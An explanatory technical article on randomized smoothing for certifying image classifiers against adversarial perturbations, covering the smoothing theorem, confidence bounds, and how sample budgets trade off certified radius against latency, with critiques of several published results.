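# Certifying the robustness of image classifiers in real time: latency targets and sample budgets

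## What does it take to certify one image, and where does the time go?

A robustness certificate for an image classifier is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular image below a stated size can alter its predicted class. Researchers want such guarantees because small changes, often too small for a person to notice, can fool the neural networks that do nearly all image classification today. For large networks the main method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and derives the guarantee from how often each class is predicted. It conventionally uses about 100,000 copies, which takes seconds to minutes. A video camera produces many images a second, so whether a certificate is ready in time to be useful depends largely on the number of copies.

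### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes digital and physical cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In two physical cases, researchers misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face recognition system with printed eyeglass frames.

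A guarantee about "small" changes needs a measure of size. Smoothing with Gaussian noise uses the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels (the full range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it comes to about two thirds of one level each. A sticker makes a much larger change. Changing a thousand values by 100 levels already gives a distance of about 12, while the radii that Cohen and colleagues certify on photographs run from 0.5 to 3.

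Most defences are empirical. Adversarial training, the best known, adds adversarial examples to the training data. It often helps, but testing can show only that the attacks tried did not work. Such claims have a poor record. NIST lists one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defences. A certificate, by contrast, covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from attacks not yet invented.

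*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a certificate as sound but not complete. If the procedure certifies an image, the classifier's answer is stable, but if it doesn't, the answer may still be stable. Complete methods, which always determine whether the answer is stable, exist for small networks. In 2019 none had scaled past roughly 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and NIST still lists poor scaling among the limits of formal verification. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

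### The smoothing theorem

The method starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier f, and builds a different classifier out of it. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every colour value of an image x, and run f on the result. Different draws of the noise may give different answers. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f gives most often over all possible draws, and the top-class probability p_A is the probability of that class. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A exceeds one half, then g gives the same answer for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

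R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts the share of a bell curve to the left of a point into that point's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

A small shift of the image can't change the vote much. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x with a spread of σ in each direction, and the noisy copies of the shifted image x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap, so any function f must give nearly the same votes on both.

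The proof puts a number on "nearly" by looking for the worst possible f. Suppose f answers "panda" on 98% of the cloud around x. The attacker's best hope is that the remaining 2% lies exactly where the shifted cloud gains the most weight over the original one. For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of their densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies along δ. So the worst 2% is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of 2.05σ from x. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to test between two hypotheses.) The shift carries the cloud towards that boundary, and the panda share falls to

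Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example the share is 85% after a shift of σ and 52% after 2σ, and it reaches 50% at 2.05σ, where the guarantee ends. Any actual network does at least as well as this worst case.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, and the number of pixels does not appear in it. It is also tight, meaning that nobody could prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone. A particular network may well be robust beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where g returns the same class for every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

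The full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Practitioners usually replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which produces the shorter formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that the full formula can still certify an image when p_A is one half or below, where the shorter one certifies nothing. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the full formula gives R = 0.36σ. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation of the shorter formula because, in their experiments, the votes that did not go to the top class typically went to a single runner-up, in which case the two formulas nearly agree.

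### Why the base classifier learns from noisy images

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is only useful if f still recognises the image under the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves a 224 × 224 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 97, nearly two hundred times a certified radius of 0.5. The sets of natural images and their noisy versions hardly overlap, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean photographs to classify the noisy ones correctly.

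Cohen and colleagues therefore add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ they use for certification. Certified accuracy fell when they trained at a different noise level, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Adding noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of test images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) argues that this dependence on special training adds computation and rules out certifying an off-the-shelf model directly. NIST mentions a way around this, which is to put a pretrained denoising network in front of a standard classifier, but the denoiser then has to run on every noisy copy too.

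### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm estimates it from samples. For example, f might classify exactly 98% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "panda" at a noise level of 0.25, but the algorithm has no access to that figure.

In a pilot round, the algorithm classifies n₀ = 100 noisy copies of the image and picks the most frequent class as the candidate. If 97 copies are classified as "panda" and 3 as "gibbon", the candidate is "panda". The algorithm does not use these 100 votes again.

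In the main round, the algorithm draws n = 100,000 fresh copies, where n is the sample budget, and counts how many f classifies as "panda". Suppose it is 98,000. The algorithm uses fresh copies because when a class wins a count partly by luck, that count is inflated. Choosing the candidate before drawing the new copies removes this bias.

The observed share, 0.98, could be slightly above the true p_A, so the algorithm replaces it with a Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact lower confidence bound for a probability. Given k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes equals α, the failure probability. Statistical software computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. With α = 0.001, the bound for 98,000 votes is about 0.9786. If p_A were lower than that, a count this high would occur less than once in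 a thousand runs.

Because the bound exceeds one half, the algorithm returns "panda" with a certified radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9786), or about 0.506. If p_A were known exactly, the radius would have been 0.513.

If the bound does not exceed one half, the algorithm abstains, returning no certified answer. The candidate needs roughly 50,500 of 100,000 votes to pass, since with 50,300 the bound is only about 0.498. A wrong guess in the pilot round almost always leads to abstention rather than a false certificate, because a candidate that is not g's class has a true probability of at most one half and passes the test with probability at most α.

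The failure probability α refers to the random draws of noise. For any given image, the procedure has at most an α chance, usually 0.001, of returning a class and radius for which the guarantee does not hold. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound, though called exact, is conservative. A count out of n can take only n + 1 values, so the actual error rate is usually below α. He gives a randomized version whose error rate is exactly α and which yields somewhat larger radii, mainly when p_A is close to 1.

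### Scoring a whole test set

Researchers compare classifiers by certifying many test images and reporting the certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This share is an estimate because a few certificates may be wrong, but Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for this made a negligible difference. Many papers also report the average certified radius over the test set, counting wrong answers and abstentions as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures for ImageNet classifiers trained with plain Gaussian noise.

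| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.476 |
| 0.50 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.733 |
| 1.00 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 12.2% | 0.875 |

The zeros come from the sample budget. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 that limit is 0.95, so no image can reach a radius of 1.0.

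Sun and colleagues want the field to give up the average certified radius, and one of their reasons matters for anyone cutting the sample budget. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is perfectly stable but wrong half the time. The other has p_A = 0.9 on every image and is always right. With 50 samples per image, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples the accurate classifier leads, 0.756 against 0.750, and with 200 the order reverses again. Because the ranking changes with the number of samples, the average radius is a poor guide to choosing that number. Certified accuracy at a radius fixed in advance also depends on the budget, but it has a clear meaning, the share of test images that are classified correctly and certified to at least that radius.

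### Where the time goes

With the conventional settings (n₀ = 100, n = 100,000, α = 0.001), one certificate takes 100,100 runs of the base classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, using ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They processed about 910 noisy copies per second. The much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark took 15 seconds each with a 110-layer network. Newer hardware is faster, but *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the sampling, still uses the 110-second figure as its reference.

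Almost none of this time is spent on statistics, because the Clopper–Pearson bound and Φ⁻¹ each take a single function call, however large n is. Drawing the noise adds little work, since each copy needs 150,528 random numbers, compared with the roughly four billion multiplications ResNet-50 performs on it.

Running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, with no visible fixed overhead. Cohen and colleagues also describe a faster procedure that predicts g's class without giving a radius, and it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. The notes that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published with their code list 1.5 seconds for 1,000 copies and 150 seconds for a full certificate. The notes and the paper give different times for the certificate, and neither explains why. *AdaptDel* (2025), which smooths text classifiers by deleting words at random, also found that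 sampling takes up most of the running time.

The time for a certificate is approximately the number of copies divided by the throughput. The copies do not depend on one another, so a graphics card can process them in batches (the published example uses 400 at a time), and several cards can share the work. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Smaller budgets have become common. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 copies as their standard of comparison, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it, but still consider smoothing too computationally demanding for many deployments. At the 2019 throughput, 2,000 copies would take about 2.2 seconds.

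Predicting an image's class takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying the prediction. With 100 copies, the prediction procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images and was right on 65%; with 10,000, it abstained on 1% and was right on 69%. A few votes are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.98 from one half, but distinguishing 0.9999 from 0.999 takes far more. The certified radius depends on that difference, since it is 3.7σ at 0.9999 and 3.1σ at 0.999.

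## How many samples does a certificate of a given size need?

The sample budget limits the certified radius, even when the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label. Each copy that gets a different label lowers the radius further. Both effects follow from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of yes-or-no outcomes, so anyone can calculate them before running a network.

### When every copy agrees

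Suppose the base classifier puts all n noisy copies in the same class. Since the copies are independent, this happens with probability p_A^n. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p_A that makes this probability equal to α, which is α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues put this bound into the radius formula to get the largest radius that n samples can certify:

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

No other fixed rule for turning votes into a bound can exceed this ceiling. If the true p_A were slightly above α^(1/n), the votes would be unanimous with probability slightly above α. A rule that returned a bound higher than that p_A after a unanimous vote would therefore be wrong more often than the permitted error rate α.

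At α = 0.001, nine unanimous votes give a bound of 0.464, so the procedure abstains. Ten give a bound of 0.501 and a negligible radius of 0.003σ. A certificate therefore needs at least 10 samples, or 14 if one vote is for another class.

| Samples n | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.759 | 0.70σ | 0.18 | 0.35 |
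| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13σ | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in n raises the ceiling by less than the one before. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds 0.96σ, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 0.61σ. *RRISE* puts the computation needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A tenth of that computation, or 10,000 samples per image, would give a ceiling of 3.20σ.

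The returns diminish because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly. Solving the ceiling formula for n shows that a radius r requires ln α / ln Φ(r/σ) unanimous votes. At α = 0.001, a radius of 1σ takes 40 votes, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114 and 4σ takes about 218,000. (Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is too low by their own formula.) The failure probability α matters much less because the formula uses only its logarithm. Making α a thousand times smaller, as a video stream might require, doubles these numbers.

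### When some copies disagree

Most images draw some dissenting votes, and the bound then falls below the observed share by a margin that depends on p_A as well as on n. Voráček gives two rates for this margin, leaving out constant factors. When np_A(1 − p_A) is much larger than 1, the margin shrinks in proportion to

√(p_A(1 − p_A) log(1/α)/n),

so ten times as many samples make it about three times smaller. When np_A(1 − p_A) is around 1, the margin shrinks in proportion to log(1/α)/n, and ten times as many samples make it ten times smaller. For p_A close to 1, the quantity np_A(1 − p_A) is roughly the expected number of dissenting votes. With almost no dissent to count, the votes show only that dissent is rarer than about 7 in n, since α^(1/n) is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n and ln(1000) is 6.9.

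Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, supplies the constants. If p̂ is the observed share of votes, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is approximately

p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) − [(2p̂ − 1)z² + 1 + p̂]/(3n),

where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or 3.09 at α = 0.001. At p̂ = 0.99 the last term is the larger of the two deductions until n reaches about 150.

The table shows the effect for two images. If p_A were known exactly, the image with a p_A of 0.99 would have a radius of 2.33σ, and the one with a p_A of 0.75 would have a radius of 0.67σ. The calculations use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound and assume that the observed share equals p_A.

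| p_A | Samples n | Votes for the top class | Lower bound | Radius | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 1.35σ | 58% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 1.98σ | 85% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.987 | 2.21σ | 95% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 0.597 | 0.25σ | 37% |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 750 | 0.706 | 0.54σ | 80% |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 0.736 | 0.63σ | 94% |

For the image with p_A = 0.99, the distance between p_A and its bound shrinks by a factor of 5.6 from 100 to 1,000 samples and by 4.0 from 1,000 to 10,000. For the image with p_A = 0.75, the factors are 3.4 and 3.3, already close to the square root of ten. At 100 samples, the bound is about twice as close to p_A for the 0.99 image as for the 0.75 image, but the 0.99 image loses more radius, 0.98σ against 0.43σ, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1.

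Small budgets also make the radius vary more between runs, even with the same image and network. With 100 samples, the image at 0.99 gets all 100 votes 37% of the time, which gives a radius of 1.50σ. It gets 99 votes another 37% of the time (1.35σ) and 98 votes 18% of the time (1.24σ).

For planning, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approximation to the expected radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)), with z = 3.29, taken from α/2. The formula drops the 1/n term and assumes that p_A is not close to 0 or 1 and that n is large enough for the vote share to follow a bell curve. At n = 100, it is fairly close for the image with p_A = 0.75, giving 0.27σ where the exact bound gives 0.25σ, but for the image with p_A = 0.99 it gives 1.72σ instead of 1.35σ. It is unsuitable for computing the certificate itself, because substituting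 a unanimous vote share for p_A gives an infinite radius.

Other approximate intervals are more accurate than this one, but their error rate can exceed α for some values of p_A, which is unacceptable for a certificate. The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees an error rate of at most α. Thulin calculates that, for two-sided intervals, it adds about 1/n to the expected length compared with the best approximate intervals, whatever the values of p_A and α. The difference is one percentage point at n = 100 and negligible at n = 100,000.

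### From a target radius to a sample budget

An application usually starts from a radius it needs. To certify a radius r, the lower bound must reach Φ(r/σ). If Δ is the distance between p_A and that value, the required number of samples is roughly

n ≈ z²p_A(1 − p_A)/Δ²,

and somewhat more once the 1/n term is included. As the target approaches the image's own limit, Δ goes to zero and the cost explodes.

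For the panda photograph, with p_A = 0.98 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.513, however many samples are drawn. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound, certifying a radius of 0.3 takes about 90 samples, and 0.4 takes about 350. A radius of 0.5 takes about 27,400, nearly eighty times as many as 0.4.

Raising the noise level σ can also reduce the number of samples needed to certify a given radius. A radius of 0.5 is 2σ at σ = 0.25 and 1σ at σ = 0.50, so the minimum falls from 301 unanimous votes to 40. But p_A and accuracy usually fall as the noise grows.

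These budgets assume that the observed share equals p_A. In practice it falls short in about half of all runs, and the image then misses its target. Raising the success rate to nine in ten requires replacing 3.09 in the formula with 3.09 + 1.28, which doubles n. Voráček points out that the usual practice fixes α and n but doesn't control this second kind of error, failing to certify an image that deserves it. The error is very rare when the true probability is far from the threshold. With a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, for example, 1,000 samples give the wrong answer with a probability of about 2 in a billion. A fixed budget is therefore larger than easy images need and too small for borderline ones, which is a reason to let n vary.

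### The cost of choosing the class

The standard procedure uses 100 copies of the image in a pilot round that only picks the candidate class. If it then computes the radius from n = 100,000 copies, the pilot round adds 0.1% to the number of network runs. At n = 1,000 it adds 10%, and at n = 100 it doubles the number, so the network runs 200 times for a radius computed from 100 copies.

One remedy is a smaller pilot. Cohen and colleagues note that n₀ can be very small because f tends to put most of its weight on the top class. With 10 pilot copies, an image with a p_A of 0.99 practically never gets the wrong candidate, and one with a p_A of 0.75 gets it about 5% of the time, even if all the other votes go to a single rival. A wrong candidate almost always leads to abstention, so shrinking the pilot loses some certificates but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The split matters a lot when the total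 is small. With 100 copies, using 50 for the pilot and 50 for the bound gives a ceiling of 1.13σ, while using 10 and 90 gives 1.45σ.

The alternative is to drop the pilot and use the same copies to choose the class and bound its probability. The certification algorithm that Seferis and colleagues print does this, as does the procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023). Both leave α unchanged, which is a limited mistake. If two classes each have a probability of exactly one half, neither should be certified, but each may pass the test by chance with a probability of up to α. The chance of a false certificate can therefore reach 2α.

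The failure probability cannot exceed 2α, however many classes there are. If p_A is at least one half, the procedure can fail by overestimating p_A or by certifying another class. Each happens with probability at most α, the second because all the other classes together have a probability of at most one half. If no class reaches one half, a two-way tie is the worst case. Running the test at α/2 therefore restores the guarantee.

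Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved a closely related result about polls. In their example, 276 of 890 Iowa Republicans named Donald Trump, 214 named Ted Cruz, and the rest were spread over other candidates. To check that the leader is really ahead, a pollster only needs to run an ordinary two-tailed test between the leader and the runner-up. Using two tails instead of one is enough to correct for picking the leader after seeing the votes, no matter how many candidates there are. Cohen and colleagues use this test in their procedure for predicting a class without a radius.

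Halving α raises the minimum from 10 samples to 11 and lowers the ceiling at n = 100 from 1.50σ to 1.45σ. The 10–90 split gives the same ceiling, so at this budget the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Either is far better than using another 100 runs for a pilot.

### Randomizing the bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound is most conservative for the most stable images. At n = 100 it never exceeds 0.933, so for any image with a higher p_A, the bound's actual error rate is zero instead of the nominal 0.001.

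Voráček's randomized version brings the error rate up to exactly α. After counting k votes, it draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and returns the p at which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

This equals the ordinary bound when W = 1 and is higher for any smaller W. If all n votes agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). At n = 100 and the median draw, W = 0.5, the radius is 1.55σ instead of 1.50σ, a gain that would otherwise take about 11% more samples. One draw in ten gives a radius of 1.70σ or more. Even nine unanimous votes can be enough for a certificate, if W is below 0.512.

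Voráček proves that his bound rules out any given value below the true p_A at least as often as any other valid bound with the same α. The proof treats each confidence bound as a test between two candidate probabilities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test compares the vote count with a threshold and decides borderline cases at random. On CIFAR-10, his bound made the drop to zero at the end of the certified accuracy curve less sudden.

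The idea goes back to W. L. Stevens in 1950, but statisticians have been reluctant to use it. Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, agrees that it dominates the Clopper–Pearson interval and sets out the objections that two people with identical data get different answers, and that the difference comes from a number unrelated to the problem. The first objection has less force for smoothing, since two runs on the same image already differ in their noise. But the random number W must be drawn once and kept, because redrawing it until the radius looks good voids the guarantee. After a unanimous vote, a W below 0.001 also gives a bound of 1 and an infinite radius. Capping the radius at a sensible value avoids this and keeps the guarantee, because a valid lower bound stays valid when it is lowered.

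Kabaila also discusses a version by E. L. Korn that takes its randomness from the order in which the votes arrived, so the same data always give the same interval. This version would not help with unanimous votes, the case that matters most for smoothing, because a unanimous vote has only one possible order and the method then returns the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Using the runner-up

The full radius formula, which also uses the runner-up's probability p_B, can certify a much larger radius than the short one when the votes against the top class are split among several rivals. Suppose 1,000 copies give the top class 750 votes and five rivals 50 each. With α split equally between the two bounds, p_A is at least 0.703 and p_B is at most 0.077, so the full formula gives a radius of 0.98σ, compared with 0.54σ from the short one. If all 250 other votes went to one rival, the full formula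 would give 0.53σ, slightly less than the short one.

It isn't settled how often the votes against the top class are split among several classes. Cohen and colleagues mostly saw a single runner-up. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) reports that a pilot of 1,000 copies reveals more competing classes than a pilot of 100 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In Voráček's comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, switching to the full formula raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

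The runner-up class isn't known in advance, so a safe approach is to bound every class separately. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that the estimation error then grows with the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each bound must hold at α/1000, which doubles log(1/α). Voráček instead splits α between two bounds, one for the top class and one for the rival with the most votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* rejects this split and gives a counterexample in which the bounds for different classes depend on one another.

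The disagreement seems to be about which samples choose the top class. If a separate pilot sample chooses it, Voráček's split is valid. The true runner-up is then one particular class, and the rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as that class, so its upper bound is at least as high. Adding the two error probabilities does not require independence. If the same samples also choose the top class, this argument does not cover every way the procedure can fail.

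*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* proposes a compromise that sorts the classes into a few buckets. The method uses a pilot of 100 copies to put the leading class in one bucket, the second in another and the rest in a third. If the third bucket has more votes than the second class, the method moves classes from it into buckets of their own. The main round then bounds each bucket's probability, dividing α by the number of buckets, typically 3 to 5, instead of by 1,000. On ImageNet with 10,000 samples, the method was strong at large radii, like the all-class correction, and at small radii, like the short formula.

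*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) avoids splitting α by bounding the gap between the top two classes directly. Its CIFAR-10 results use the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is twice the radius divided by σ. At a margin of 2.5, certified accuracy rises from 58.2% to 61.4%. The paper also reports 53.8% at every margin from 3.0 to 4.5, where the standard method certifies nothing. Those figures cannot be valid, because a margin of 4.5 (a radius of 2.25σ) takes at least 562 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, and the standard method's cutoff corresponds to about 100.

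### Using scores instead of votes

A network normally produces a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and counting votes discards most of that information. The smoothing theorem also holds for the average score, with the same radius formula. The certificate then applies to a different smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the highest average score. This may not be the class with the most votes.

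Liang estimates the average with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives narrow bounds when the scores vary little. It subtracts two terms from the observed average,

√(2V ln(1/α)/n) + 7 ln(1/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the scores. Suppose the scores for one class average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 samples the bound on the average is 0.722 and the radius 0.59σ, compared with 0.54σ for an image that gets 75% of the votes. With 100 samples the second term alone takes off 0.16, and the radius is 0.13σ against 0.25σ.

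Even if all 100 scores were 1, the empirical Bernstein bound would certify only 0.98σ, while counting votes certifies 1.50σ. Liang also uses tighter bounds based on a hypothetical betting game. These cannot exceed α^(1/n) either, because a bound valid for all scores must also be valid for a network whose scores are always 0 or 1.

Getting larger radii from the same samples requires an extra assumption about the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* assumes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes, and uses it to calculate larger radii. But it estimates that limit by searching for the steepest change near the image, which the search can miss. The paper therefore presents these radii as approximations that help explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks beyond their certified radius.

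## How much certified robustness is lost when the budget is cut?

The loss on a single image follows from its top-class probability p_A. The loss over a test set also depends on how p_A is distributed across the images, which varies between classifiers. In *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023) reported that the average certified radius shrinks surprisingly little, even with a hundredth of the samples.

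A longer paper from a year later, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), gives measurements and a formula to explain them. According to its abstract, cutting the number of samples by a factor of 10 or 100 usually reduces the radius by about 20%. The paper's measurements support that figure for a tenfold cut, but not for a hundredfold one.

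### The measurements

Seferis and colleagues used the trained classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released and kept α at 0.001. They certified every 20th test image of CIFAR-10 and every 100th of ImageNet, which gave 500 images from each. They repeated this with seven budgets, from 25 to 10,000 samples. The table gives the average certified radius for four of these budgets.

| Test set | σ | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
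|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.189 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

Cutting the budget from 10,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the average radius by 13–19% on CIFAR-10 and, according to the printed figures, by 18–30% on ImageNet. At 100 samples, the loss is 45–49% on CIFAR-10 and 51–56% on ImageNet. At 25 samples, between a fifth and a quarter of the radius remains.

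The ImageNet rows appear to contain two errors. The last column almost certainly belongs to 100,000 samples rather than 10,000. Its values are nearly identical to the averages that Sun and colleagues report for the same kind of classifier at 100,000. The ceiling on the radius also supports this reading. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the ceiling by 0.74σ, and no image can gain much more than that. At σ = 0.25 this is 0.18 per image, and only about two thirds of the images are classified correctly, so the average could rise by about 0.12, but the printed values rise by 0.144. Seferis and colleagues also describe the ImageNet loss in their text as the result of going from 100,000 samples to 100.

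The other error is the entry of 0.602 for σ = 0.50 at 1,000 samples. The paper gives 0.471 at 500 samples, so the average radius would have to rise by 0.131. Doubling the budget raises the ceiling on the certified radius by only 0.13 at this noise level, and the average can't rise by that much when barely more than half the images are classified correctly. In the other two ImageNet rows, the average radius grows by 10–11% between 500 and 1,000 samples, which suggests a true value near 0.52.

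With these corrections, the ImageNet classifiers lose roughly 24–30% of their average radius when the budget falls from 100,000 samples to 1,000, and a little over half when it falls to 100. The printed table makes small budgets look worse than this because the cuts are ten times deeper than its labels indicate. A hundredfold cut still reduces the average radius by more than 20%. On CIFAR-10, where the labels seem to be right, a hundredfold cut from 10,000 to 100 reduces it by nearly half.

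The losses at the smallest budgets are also slightly understated, because the published algorithm skips the pilot round but doesn't halve α. Halving it would lower the largest certifiable radius at 25 samples from 0.70σ to 0.64σ.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), which proposes a different way to save time, used 100-sample certification as its baseline and also found that the average radius fell by more than half. It concludes that so few samples badly compromise the results, whereas Seferis and colleagues write that the radius falls by "merely 50%". Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the radius an application needs.

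### A formula for the average loss

Seferis and colleagues explain their measurements with a simple approximation. The share of the average radius that survives with n samples, compared with an unlimited number, is about

1 − 1.64 · z/√n,

where z is 3.29 at α = 0.001. They derive it in four steps.

1. They replace the Clopper–Pearson bound with the normal approximation p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).
2. They replace Φ⁻¹(p), which has no simple formula, with an approximation that Haim Shore published in 1982, (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975.
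3. They treat the resulting curve as a straight line near p_A. The surviving share of one image's radius is then 1 − 0.135 · h(p_A) · z/√n, where h is a function of p_A alone.
4. They observe that h is almost constant for p_A above 0.8, at about 12.14. Since 0.135 × 12.14 is 1.64, every image in that range keeps the same share, and so does the average.

The derivation assumes that nearly all images have a p_A above some value β of at least 0.8. If p_A is instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the factor 1.64 becomes 2. The paper supports the first assumption with histograms of p_A for several classifiers, most of them heavily skewed towards 1, and describes the share of images with p_A below 0.5 as close to zero.

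That description doesn't fit the classifiers very well. Sun and colleagues found that 20–50% of CIFAR-10 images have a p_A below one half after training, and the released ImageNet classifiers misclassify 33–56% of images. This doesn't affect the formula, because images with a p_A below one half add nothing to the average radius at any budget and so drop out of the ratio.

The table compares the formula with the measurements, taking the largest budget as 10,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for ImageNet. It omits the faulty ImageNet entry.

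| Samples n | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, formula | ImageNet, measured | ImageNet, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22–24% | below zero | 20–22% | below zero |
| 50 | 38–41% | 25% | 32–36% | 24% |
| 100 | 51–55% | 49% | 44–49% | 47% |
| 250 | 65–72% | 70% | 56–61% | 67% |
| 500 | 73–80% | 80% | 63–69% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 81–87% | 88% | 70–76% | 84% |

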